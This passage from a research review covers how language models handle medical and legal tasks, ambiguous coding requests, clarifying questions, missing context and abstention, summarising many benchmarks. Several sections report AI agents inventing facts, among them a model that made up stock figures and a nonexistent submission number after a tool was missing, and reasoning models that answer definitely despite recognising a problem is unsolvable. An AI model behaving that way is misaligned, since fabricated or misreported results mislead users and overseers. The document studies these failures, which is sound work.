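| Gemma 3 4B | 32.1% | MedGemma 4B | 37.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.1% | MedGemma 27B | 50.2% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 60.3% | Baichuan-M3 | 59.8% |

Medical training helped the two smaller models on tasks with checkable answers, but not the largest. On open-ended tasks, the largest model's medical version, Baichuan-M3, did beat the general model it was trained from, by 56.8% to 51.6%. The best general models beat every medical model on both kinds of task, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest win rate on checkable answers, at 66.3%. A buyer who can use any model therefore gets more from a stronger general one than from these specialised versions.

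Warner and colleagues also noticed that medically tuned models were more likely to ignore instructions about answer format, and they had to write a more tolerant grader to credit correct answers. Software that expects a single letter would treat a correct answer in the wrong format as a failure.

Other comparisons are less favourable to medical models. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested pairs of general and specialised models on appraising biomedical articles and found a significant difference in only one pair. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the strongest general models clearly beat its 81.7% on treatment-management plans. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out that comparisons like the one with Gemini can't isolate the effect of medical training, because the models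 also differ in size and generation.

The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is thinner, but it agrees with the fine-tuning experiments. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models transferred poorly to rare types of medical image, and describes general models as a viable alternative for these images.

### Medical and legal products

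Commercial products add search, private databases and their own instructions to a model, so a comparison between products tests all of these at once. In the largest such comparison in medicine, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The 620 questions came from real users of OpenEvidence, a specialist clinical reference tool. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and the rest were ties. OpenEvidence also led Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

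The questions chosen probably helped OpenEvidence, because they came from the people its developers had tuned it for. Its lead in accuracy, measured as wins minus losses, fell from 24.7 points on these questions to 14.1 on questions from a public benchmark. The company also sent out the surveys and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users, and don't conclude that general models can't answer such questions.

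A June 2026 study from NYU Langone found the opposite. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that general models beat OpenEvidence and its rival medical product UpToDate Expert AI on 500 benchmark questions and 100 real clinical ones. Critics objected that the general models might have trained on the benchmark answers. That objection is weaker for the clinical questions, where blinded physicians judged the answers, though they may have rewarded fluent writing. The two studies used different questions and different versions of some models, so neither refutes the other. Giving the models the same instructions and retrieved documents would show how much of any lead came from the model.

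Exam questions can no longer settle whether specialised models outperform general ones. TechTarget reports that OpenEvidence's newer model answered all 660 questions of one medical exam set correctly, while three general models each missed between two and six, scoring 99.1% to 99.7%.

Legal products show a similar split between knowledge and sources. Vals AI's 2025 study, *VLAIR*, tested three specialised legal products and ChatGPT on the same 200 legal research questions. Lawyers and law librarians judged the answers blind. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, the same as the legal products' average, but the legal products scored six points higher for citing relevant and valid sources. ChatGPT searched the open web, while legal products often search only their own databases. This difference is a simpler explanation for the better citations than a better model would be. It may also explain why ChatGPT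 did better on sources when a question needed the latest information. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so the products in the study may be better than the market as a whole.

### Where a small specialist wins

Small models do well when the task is stable and there are plenty of labelled local examples. In the font study, a large vision model adapted with LoRA was no more accurate than ResNet-50, a much smaller standard network. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a specialist model, beat much larger general models on medical image tasks and lost only a little performance on general tests. The smallest MedGemma cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison.

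A specialised model also has the advantage of learning local rules. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* trained a text model with 0.1 billion parameters to sort patients' requests into one hospital's categories. The model beat a general model and a medical one, both far larger, though the researchers acknowledge that neither had been trained on the hospital's data. Still, a model can learn which requests a particular hospital counts as refills from a few thousand labelled requests, but not from medical knowledge alone.

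The small model's advantage holds for the conditions in the local data. If the hospital changes its categories, the small model needs new labels, whereas a general model may only need new instructions.

### Robustness tests of biomedical models

Buyers often can't find out what specialisation has done to a model's robustness. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 50 broadly trained biomedical models in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence was consistent performance across several datasets, reported for 33.3%. Only 9.8% had results on data from external sites and 5.9% on deliberately shifted data. The percentages fit a total of 51 models, so these would be five and three models.

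The review measures what developers tested and published, so it doesn't show that a third of these models are fragile. A model without a published test could be robust. Consistent scores are also weak evidence of robustness, because the datasets may all come from similar hospitals and scanners.

Xian and colleagues recommend listing the changes that matter for each use and testing the model on them. For a tool that drafts reports on MRI scans, their list includes scanners from the four leading manufacturers, common imaging faults and images that aren't MRI scans. Running the original model through the same tests would show whether fine-tuning had made it less robust.

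## Ambiguous instructions

Narrow systems can also fail on familiar material when a request has more than one reasonable meaning. One exercise in MBPP, a public set of short Python tasks, calls for a function that returns the maximum value in a mixed list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave this exercise to Claude Sonnet 4.5 several times. Each time, the model wrote code that returns the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's tests require the largest whole number. For a list containing 3, 5, 7.5 and "apple", the code returns 7.5 instead of the intended 5. The model's output included no clarifying question and no sign that the request could be read another way.

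*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an ambiguous request. Let F_I(x) be the correct output for input x under reading I. A request is ambiguous if it has two plausible readings, I and J, and at least one input x for which F_I(x) ≠ F_J(x). For example, "Remove duplicate occurrences" is ambiguous because, given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, a program could drop every repeated number and return 1, 3, 5, or keep one copy of each and return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Even a clear request can lack a fact that the system needs. This problem, missing context, is separate from ambiguity, but deleting a detail from a request can cause either one.

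Requests are often ambiguous even when somebody has tried to make them clear. İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) examined 155 plotting requests from a dataset based on StackOverflow questions in *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation*. They judged 57% of the requests ambiguous, although the dataset's makers had meant them to be unambiguous. About three quarters of the ambiguous requests left out a detail such as the marker shape or legend position. Annotators agreed only moderately on a sample of 25, so another team might get a different figure. Many of these omissions would do little harm, since a user can fix a wrong marker in seconds.

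### Why models commit to one reading

Training gives a model little reason to ask clarifying questions. Most training examples pair a request with a single answer, so the model learns to answer right away. Automatic graders then reward finished work. Suppose a grader gives one point for code that passes hidden tests and zero for anything else. A guess with a 60% chance of passing earns 0.6 points on average, while a question earns nothing. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) argue in *ClarEval* that current benchmarks encourage guessing in this way.

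Models also guess at ambiguous requests outside of coding. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a question about a company's operating loss carryforward that doesn't specify a year, when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Models often pick a year without asking which one is meant.

### Ten attempts that agree on the wrong reading

If a request has two readings, one might expect repeated attempts to split between them. Several tools rely on this by sampling multiple programs, running them on the same inputs, and asking the user a question if the outputs differ.

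Richter and Papadakis tested three models on deliberately vague versions of programming tasks. For each task they sampled up to ten programs, stopping as soon as two behaved differently. If all ten behaved identically, they counted the task as a semantic collapse. This happened on 50% to 73% of the vague MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness.

Collapse is harmless when the programs follow the intended reading, so the table shows how often all ten of GPT-4.1-mini's programs agreed and were wrong.

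| Tasks | Original wording | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous wording | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, requirement left out | 11.1% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory requirements | 11.1% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 32.4% | 31.9% |

Vague instructions at least doubled the failure rate on MBPP and HumanEval but made no difference on LiveCodeBench. Failures on LiveCodeBench probably reflect hard problems more than misread ones, so the failure rate includes ordinary programming errors as well as misunderstandings.

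Taking more samples cannot reveal a reading that the model never produces, and finding a rare reading can take many samples. If a model produces a second reading 5% of the time, ten samples will all miss it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To be 95% confident that no other reading has more than a 1% chance of appearing, a developer needs about 300 programs per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for MBPP's 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one program per task.

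In a simulation of the whole procedure, a second model answered GPT-4.1-mini's questions. Success on the MBPP tasks with ambiguous wording rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% achieved with the original wording. For the 23.0% of tasks in the table, the model wrote a wrong program and asked no question. Some questions were unhelpful because they came from differences between the model's own programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model asks the user about empty lists.

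Disagreement between samples is still a good reason to ask the user for clarification, although agreement is weak evidence that the request was clear. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of programs that GPT-4 had written for the same request. On one set of tasks, they found that ambiguity doubled the share of pairs that behaved differently, from 14% to 28%.

### When a question is worth its cost

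Suppose the likeliest reading of a request has probability p, acting on a wrong reading costs the user 20 minutes, and answering a question costs 2 minutes and settles the matter. Acting immediately has an expected cost of 20(1 − p) minutes, so asking pays when

20(1 − p) > 2, that is, when p < 0.9.

A system should ask a clarifying question when p, the probability that its preferred reading is correct, is below 1 − c/L, where c is the time the question takes and L is the time an error wastes. If a question takes 2 minutes and an error wastes 20, the threshold is 90%. The request "output the square of A + B" could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. If 98% of the people who write it mean (A + B)², the system should write the code without asking. But if an error would waste a working day of 480 minutes, the threshold rises to 99.6% and the system should ask. The threshold falls if the answer may not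 help. When users can give a useful answer only half the time, asking saves time in the 20-minute case only if p is below 80%.

Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer its value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work from 1956 and 1966. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues built agents that weigh this benefit against the user's effort. The agents matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also rates a question by how much the answer should improve the result, rather than by how much uncertainty it removes. For example, a system may have no idea which of two file names a user prefers, but asking is hardly worthwhile if renaming the file takes five seconds.

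How much a question burdens the user also depends on what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent can search for a missing detail itself, which leaves that person free to help with the other tasks, or it can ask and keep working while it waits.

Operators can measure both costs, but p usually has to come from the model, which estimates it badly. In Richter and Papadakis's test, GPT-4.1-mini's ten programs agreed on 50.3% of the MBPP tasks with ambiguous wording and were unanimously wrong on 23.0%, so unanimous programs were right only about 54% of the time. A system that treated unanimity as near-certainty would act when it should ask under the rule. Ordinary programming errors account for some of these failures, but subtracting the 11.1% of tasks that failed the same way with the original wording only raises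 the figure to about 76%.

Asking a model whether an instruction is ambiguous doesn't work reliably either. When Yang and colleagues asked models this about software requirements, only about half of the requirements the models flagged were ambiguous. Half of all the requirements tested were ambiguous, so flagging every one would have been just as precise. In one test, Claude 3.5 caught 97% of the requirements with an ambiguous word, but its precision of 51% implies that it also flagged about 94% of the clear ones. The models tested date from early 2025 or before.

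### Ambig-SWE

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of asking for clarification in realistic work. It uses the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects. Reviewers had already checked that these issues were clear enough to solve, and each has tests for the finished code. For *Ambig-SWE*, GPT-4o summarized each issue, leaving out the details needed for a fix.

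The researchers ran coding agents under three conditions. In the full condition, the agent received the original issue and the developers' comments on it. In the hidden condition, it received only a summary of the issue. In the interactive condition, it received the summary and a prompt that required it to ask questions, with GPT-4o playing the user. All six models did significantly better in the interactive condition than in the hidden one, with relative gains of up to 74%, but significantly worse than in the full condition.

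The first column below combines the paper's success rates for issues where the agent learned which files to change and issues where it didn't.

| Model | Success when asking | As a share of success with the full issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.6% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 54.9% | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 39.9% | Up to 80% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 27.8% | Up to 80% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 7.3% | 59% |
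| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 54% |

The figures for the two strongest models are uncertain because the paper's text gives 46% and 41.8% elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4's hidden condition also covered only 100 issues because, without the missing details, the agent explored so much code that a full run would have been too expensive.

The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, information that many real users wouldn't have and that the full condition didn't include. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the issues on which it obtained file locations and 37.9% of the others. However, it obtained the locations on only 9% of issues, so they can't explain much of its overall success. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 60.8% of issues even without them.

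In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a full issue or a summary and let them decide whether to ask questions. They tried three prompts that encouraged asking to increasing degrees. The table shows how often each agent chose correctly, by asking when it had a summary and not asking when it had the full issue. An agent that never asked would score 50%.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
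|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, even when the prompt described them as essential to success. It could use the answers, though, since it solved over half the issues when the researchers forced it to ask. Llama 3.1 asked too often. With strong encouragement, it asked questions about 93% of the full issues, almost the same share as for the summaries (94%). Even Claude Sonnet 4, at its best, asked no questions about 18% of the summaries.

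A good agent also has to choose its questions well. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. When forced to ask, Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0 questions per issue, compared with 4.0 for Claude Sonnet 4, and it could have answered some of its questions by reading the code.

### Which kinds of ambiguity models notice

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 419 programming tasks. Two PhD students deleted one to three necessary details from each task and, for each detail, recorded a question that would recover it. At each turn, the model could ask one question or write the code. The table shows the highest rate at which any of five models, running without extended reasoning, asked the recorded question.

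| What the task leaves open | Example of a useful question | Best hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | How many decimal places? | 100% |
| Units | Seconds or minutes? | 66.7% |
| Contents of a collection | What makes an element active? | At most 16.7% |
| Comparison rules | How should ties be broken? | 12.5% |

Only two of the five models ever asked whether updates happen one by one or all at once. Models seem to detect a missing number or unit more easily than a missing rule about how a program should behave. The rates look like simple fractions, such as two thirds and one eighth, so some types probably had only a few cases.

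Most models asked too few questions. The tasks needed 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 and GPT-5 asked 0.70. On tasks with two missing details, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time. Extended reasoning didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask. It raised the model's success rate with complete requirements from 48.8% to 50.0%, but lowered its success rate on the ambiguous tasks from 38.2% to 34.3%. Fang and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model work out the details of an interpretation it has already chosen.

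ClarEval divides ambiguity into three types and creates each by rewriting clear tasks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o wrote correct code without asking any questions.

| Type | Clear request | Ambiguous version | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | Return the sum of all even numbers in a list | Process a list of integers | 9.8% |
| Missing constraint | Find the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string | Find a palindrome using the string | 10.4% |
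| Vague term | Sort a list of dictionaries by "id" | Organize the items based on "id" | 6.7% |

GPT-4o succeeded on 89.0% of the tasks once it had the missing information. The drop of about 80 points shows how much information the rewriting removed, but it is a poor measure of how well the model handles ambiguity, because nobody could reliably guess that "process a list of integers" means adding up the even ones.

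Li and colleagues conclude that vague terms are the hardest type. The success rates correspond to 16 correct answers out of 164 for missing goals, 11 for vague terms and 17 for missing constraints, so the ranking is based on a difference of only five or six tasks. When the researchers told agents to ask about anything unclear, GPT-5-Coder recovered about 95% of the missing details for all three types. It took slightly longer with vague terms, getting each detail after an average of 1.6 turns, compared with 1.4 for missing goals.

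Vague terms may still be easy to overlook. In one example, CodeLlama took "organize" to mean sorting in ascending order and wrote the code immediately, while GPT-5-Coder asked whether the user wanted sorting and in which direction.

### Training a model to ask better questions

Since prompts alone work unevenly, developers can reward useful questions in training. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters that asks questions before a separate coding agent begins work. They first ran the coding agent on 700 vague issues to learn which missing information mattered most. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure were most strongly associated with success, though the results were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

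Their reward is the average of four scores:

1. The share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. The share that are specific to this issue and different from one another.
3. The share that the user could answer, judged by whether the full issue contains the answer.
4. The average importance of the information requested, using the weights from the first experiment.

A set of questions that falls below the threshold at one stage gets no credit for later stages. Without this rule, a model could score well on the third measure by asking for facts the user had already given.

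The researchers tested the questions on 250 vague issues, using the same coding agent throughout.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. Its 1.2-point lead amounts to three issues, too few to show that its questions were better overall. About 26% of CLARITI's questions were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

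Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that success levelled off as the number of questions rose, while the share that users could answer fell. This may partly be because difficult issues prompt more questions. When the agent was trained without the third score, it solved only 24.4% of issues, hardly more than with no questions, which is stronger evidence that the choice of questions matters. The researchers blame unanswerable questions for cluttering the agent's input, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%.

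*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* rewards questions more directly. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio. If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is log 4, and if it changes nothing, the reward is zero. The method requires training tasks with known answers, but not a list of important kinds of information.

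### How closely the tests resemble real requests

Requests made vague by deleting details differ from those that were unclear to begin with. When Ambig-SWE compared its summaries with real issues that reviewers had marked as unclear, the real issues contained more code, error messages and links. At least half of the summaries kept no more than about 3% of the names and other specific entities in the original. An agent given a real unclear issue may therefore have more information, but it may also find it harder to notice what is missing. ClarEval had two experts rate 50 of its requests for naturalness, and the average was 4.12 out of 5, close to the 4.25 for real StackOverflow questions. This suggests that the requests are worded realistically, but it doesn't show that real users leave out the same details.

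Simulated users also answer immediately, have the complete specification and never change their minds, while a real user might misunderstand the question or take until the next morning to reply. The gains from asking are therefore probably smaller in many deployments than in these tests. On the other hand, a simulated user limited to the text of an issue can't supply what its real author knew but never wrote down. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask more readily.

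More detail doesn't always help, either. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), an exploratory study that compared pairs of prompts by hand, found cases in which removing an important constraint led a model to write correct code. But this doesn't make vagueness a sensible policy. Richter and Papadakis tested three models on that study's vague versions of HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, and all three did worse on average, by 2.3 to 12.7 percentage points in a single attempt.

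The losses on MBPP were much larger, at 36 to 67 points. Richter and Papadakis think that the example inputs and outputs in HumanEval and LiveCodeBench partly made up for the vague descriptions. A case from ClarifyCodeBench fits this explanation. The task was to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string, and the original included an example in which ABC becomes ABCBA. A model solved the task with the example, but when the example was removed, it appended the whole string in reverse, which turns ABC into ABCCBA, a palindrome but not the shortest.

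## Missing context

A request can be clear but impossible to fulfil correctly because a fact is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The answer is 40 mg for an 8 kg dog and 100 mg for a 20 kg dog.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) formally distinguishes missing context from ambiguity. It describes a task as a set of variables, some known values, rules that connect the variables, and a target to work out. An ambiguous request translates into several such problems, each with its own answer. When context is missing, there is only one problem, but the rules and known values don't determine the target. In the dog's case, the target is the dose d, the rule is d = 5w, and the weight w is unknown. Asking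 for w is enough to solve the problem, but asking for the dog's age would not help.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the owner sends this question to a veterinary clinic's automated assistant.

| Outcome | What the assistant does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look it up | Finds 20 kg in the clinic's records and answers "100 mg" | The record is old and the dog's weight has changed |
| Ask | Asks what the dog weighs | The owner guesses |
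| Decline | Gives no dose and refers the owner to the clinic | The owner waits for an answer that was in the records |
| Invent | Assumes a weight of 20 kg and answers "100 mg" | An 8 kg dog gets two and a half times its dose |

An agent that looks up the weight and one that invents it can send the owner the same message, so the owner can't tell a sound answer from a dangerous one. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents handle everyday tasks, therefore separates assumptions that an agent flags from those it doesn't. The answer "100 mg if she weighs 20 kg" still contains a guess, but the owner can see it and correct it.

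Recent models respond differently when something they need is missing. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the agent lacked a tool that the task required. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools, invented stock figures such as 1,200 bottles of water, and reported a submission number that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and offered the user three options, GPT-5.5 reported that the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed. One case is not enough to rank the models, but it shows that models can avoid inventing an answer.

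Agents also fail to look for facts they could find. *ACCORD* (2026) describes agents that assume what a file contains without opening it, or that stop exploring once they have used the tools they already know. Even an explicit warning may not help. In an example from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), GPT 5.4 had information that a database column did not exist but queried it anyway.

Clear reporting rules can make models much less likely to invent details when a lookup fails. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave models a tool call that had already failed and examined their reports to the user. A structured policy for reporting evidence cut the rate of invented details from 28.3% to 0.8% and raised the rate of useful responses from 74.9% to 98.8%. Every task in this test was blocked, so the result doesn't show whether the policy makes models too cautious when a lookup succeeds.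 Some failures are harder to notice. Only two of the eight types of tool failure in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) come with a signal that something went wrong.

### When retrieved text is not enough

Systems that work from documents usually look facts up by retrieval. They search a collection for passages related to the question and add them to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer. The passages may be on the right subject but lack the fact needed to answer the question.

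*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates this problem from a model's failure to use the context it receives. It defines context as sufficient if and only if the information in it supports some plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to name Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The supported answer need not be true, so an outdated weight in the dog's record would count as sufficient context. This definition is useful because a system can apply it during deployment, when nobody has supplied the right answer.

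The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand, 63 as having sufficient context and 52 as having insufficient context. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels, so they used it to label larger datasets. The table shows how five models did on the hand-labelled pairs.

| Model | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong | Sufficient: wrong |
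|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

There are so few questions that one answer changes a score by about two points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. But every model gave wrong answers to at least 15% of the questions it had too little information to answer.

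Joren and colleagues also found that models declined to answer less often once they had retrieved text. On FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval and only 18.6% with it. Much of that drop is desirable because the retrieved text was sufficient to answer 77.4% of the questions, so the wrong answers in the table are better evidence of overconfidence than the drop is.

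A system could simply decline whenever the context is insufficient, but it would lose many correct answers. On the larger datasets, leading models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, because they knew the missing fact from training, inferred it or guessed a yes-or-no answer. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers would be wrong, and withheld the riskiest ones. This selective answering raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%. The sufficiency label added nothing for Gemma 27B on one dataset, where the model was rarely right anyway. (The choice of a confidence threshold belongs with handing work to people.)

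Researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small model, on 2,000 examples. In 400 of them, the context was insufficient to answer the question, so the researchers replaced the answer with "I don't know". On one dataset, the share of questions the model declined fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples all trained the model to answer, which may have outweighed the effect of the 400.

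### Reasoning and abstention

Declining to answer for lack of information is called abstention. AbstentionBench measures it with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. They counted any response that avoided a definite answer as an abstention, including one that pointed out what was missing. A smaller model classified the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

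The 20 models almost always abstained on questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never did on one set of medical questions. Size made little difference, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar average scores.

Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, made abstention worse. Abstention fell by 24% on average in two reasoning models compared with the ordinary models they came from. It fell even in mathematics, where the same training had improved accuracy on answerable problems. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally that a problem is unsolvable without stating this in their answers.

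A likely cause is that this training rewards correct final answers, which encourages guessing, as it does with ambiguous requests. Telling models when to abstain improved the results without making them decline many more answerable questions.

Newer results suggest that the effect depends on how developers train the model. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 13 models with extended reasoning turned on and off, so the weights were identical in both conditions. With retrieved text, reasoning raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by 11.6 points in the other seven. In robot tasks, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that more reasoning lowered abstention in GPT 5.4. The six models in that study declined 41.3% of instructions when the object was missing, but only 2.6% when it was ambiguous. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified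 Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) changes the reward to favour shorter reasoning.

### Finding the one missing fact

QuestBench tests whether models can work out what to ask when a problem is missing one fact needed to solve it. The model chooses a question from a list, and a choice is correct only if the answer would make the problem solvable. The table gives the best score of any model under any prompt and the score of a simple program that searches up to ten steps.

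| Problem | Average number of variables | Best model | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths in equations | 3.5 | 99.3% | 100% |
| School maths in words | 3.5 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Logic puzzles | 37.9 | 49.9% | 99.8% |
| Planning how to stack blocks | 46.0 | 47.3% | 93.9% |

The maths problems have so few variables that a model can check nearly all of them. In the longer problems, it has to work back from the target through a chain of rules to find the gap. A model that can solve the complete problem can still fail to identify what is missing. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking found a valid plan for 4,273 of the block problems when given the missing fact, but without it chose the right question to ask for only 53.8% of those problems.

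These models date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones still have trouble obtaining facts. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures how much models' plans lose through errors. When models received every relevant fact, their first plans had losses of 0.03–0.26. When they had to get the hidden facts by asking people, the losses were 0.60–0.98, mostly because plans failed outright. For every model, the hidden facts caused more loss than errors in solving the problem. But on one set of hard tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 0.59 even with all the facts.

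### The same facts in pieces

Users often supply the missing facts later, but models may use them badly. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared giving a model all the information at once with giving it in pieces. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. When the information comes in pieces, a simulated user first asks how long it will take before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per message.

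The researchers ran 15 models on 600 instructions from six kinds of task, ten times in each condition. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the information came in pieces over several messages. Listing the same pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the drop. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

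Laban and colleagues divided the loss into a loss of ability and a loss of consistency. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs of one instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so they concluded that the models mostly lost consistency.

This conclusion depends partly on the definitions. Four of the six tasks score each run as either 0 or 100. A model that succeeds in nine runs out of ten with the full instruction, and in three out of ten when it gets the instruction in pieces, has an aptitude of 100 in both conditions. Its whole decline therefore counts as unreliability, even though it usually fails when the instruction comes in pieces. Turning off random word choice reduced GPT-4o's unreliability to 2.8 points with full instructions but left it at about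 30 points in conversations, so randomness is not the main cause there.

The models tended to propose a complete solution too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on it after the user had supplied the real facts. GPT-4o averaged 59.1% on four tasks when it received the facts in pieces, 76.6% when a final message repeated them all, and 90.9% when it received the same list at the start. The 14-point difference between the last two scores probably comes from the earlier, mistaken attempts, which were still in the model's input.

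Rewriting the conversation as one complete request removes those attempts. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate model call to do the rewriting, and tests it on newer models with the facts in a more natural order.

| Model | All at once | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
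| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(The paper prints 92.7% as GPT-5.2's average in the first column, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

Rewriting recovered 20 to 24 points without changing the model that did the task. Forgetting seems to be a minor cause, because a memory tool that retrieved earlier facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only about three points.

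Liu and colleagues argue that better training alone can't close the gap, because a model has to guess what an unclear user means. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) provide evidence against this in *Found in Conversation*. They trained five small models to wait or ask while information was missing, and then to give the answers they would have given if everything had been in one message. This closed 75–100% of the gap on maths problems. However, the models were trained and tested on the same kind of problem, and every conversation eventually supplied all the facts, so the result may not hold for users who never supply them.

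### When people leave facts out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, then named relevant conditions and chose a response, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches and health websites.

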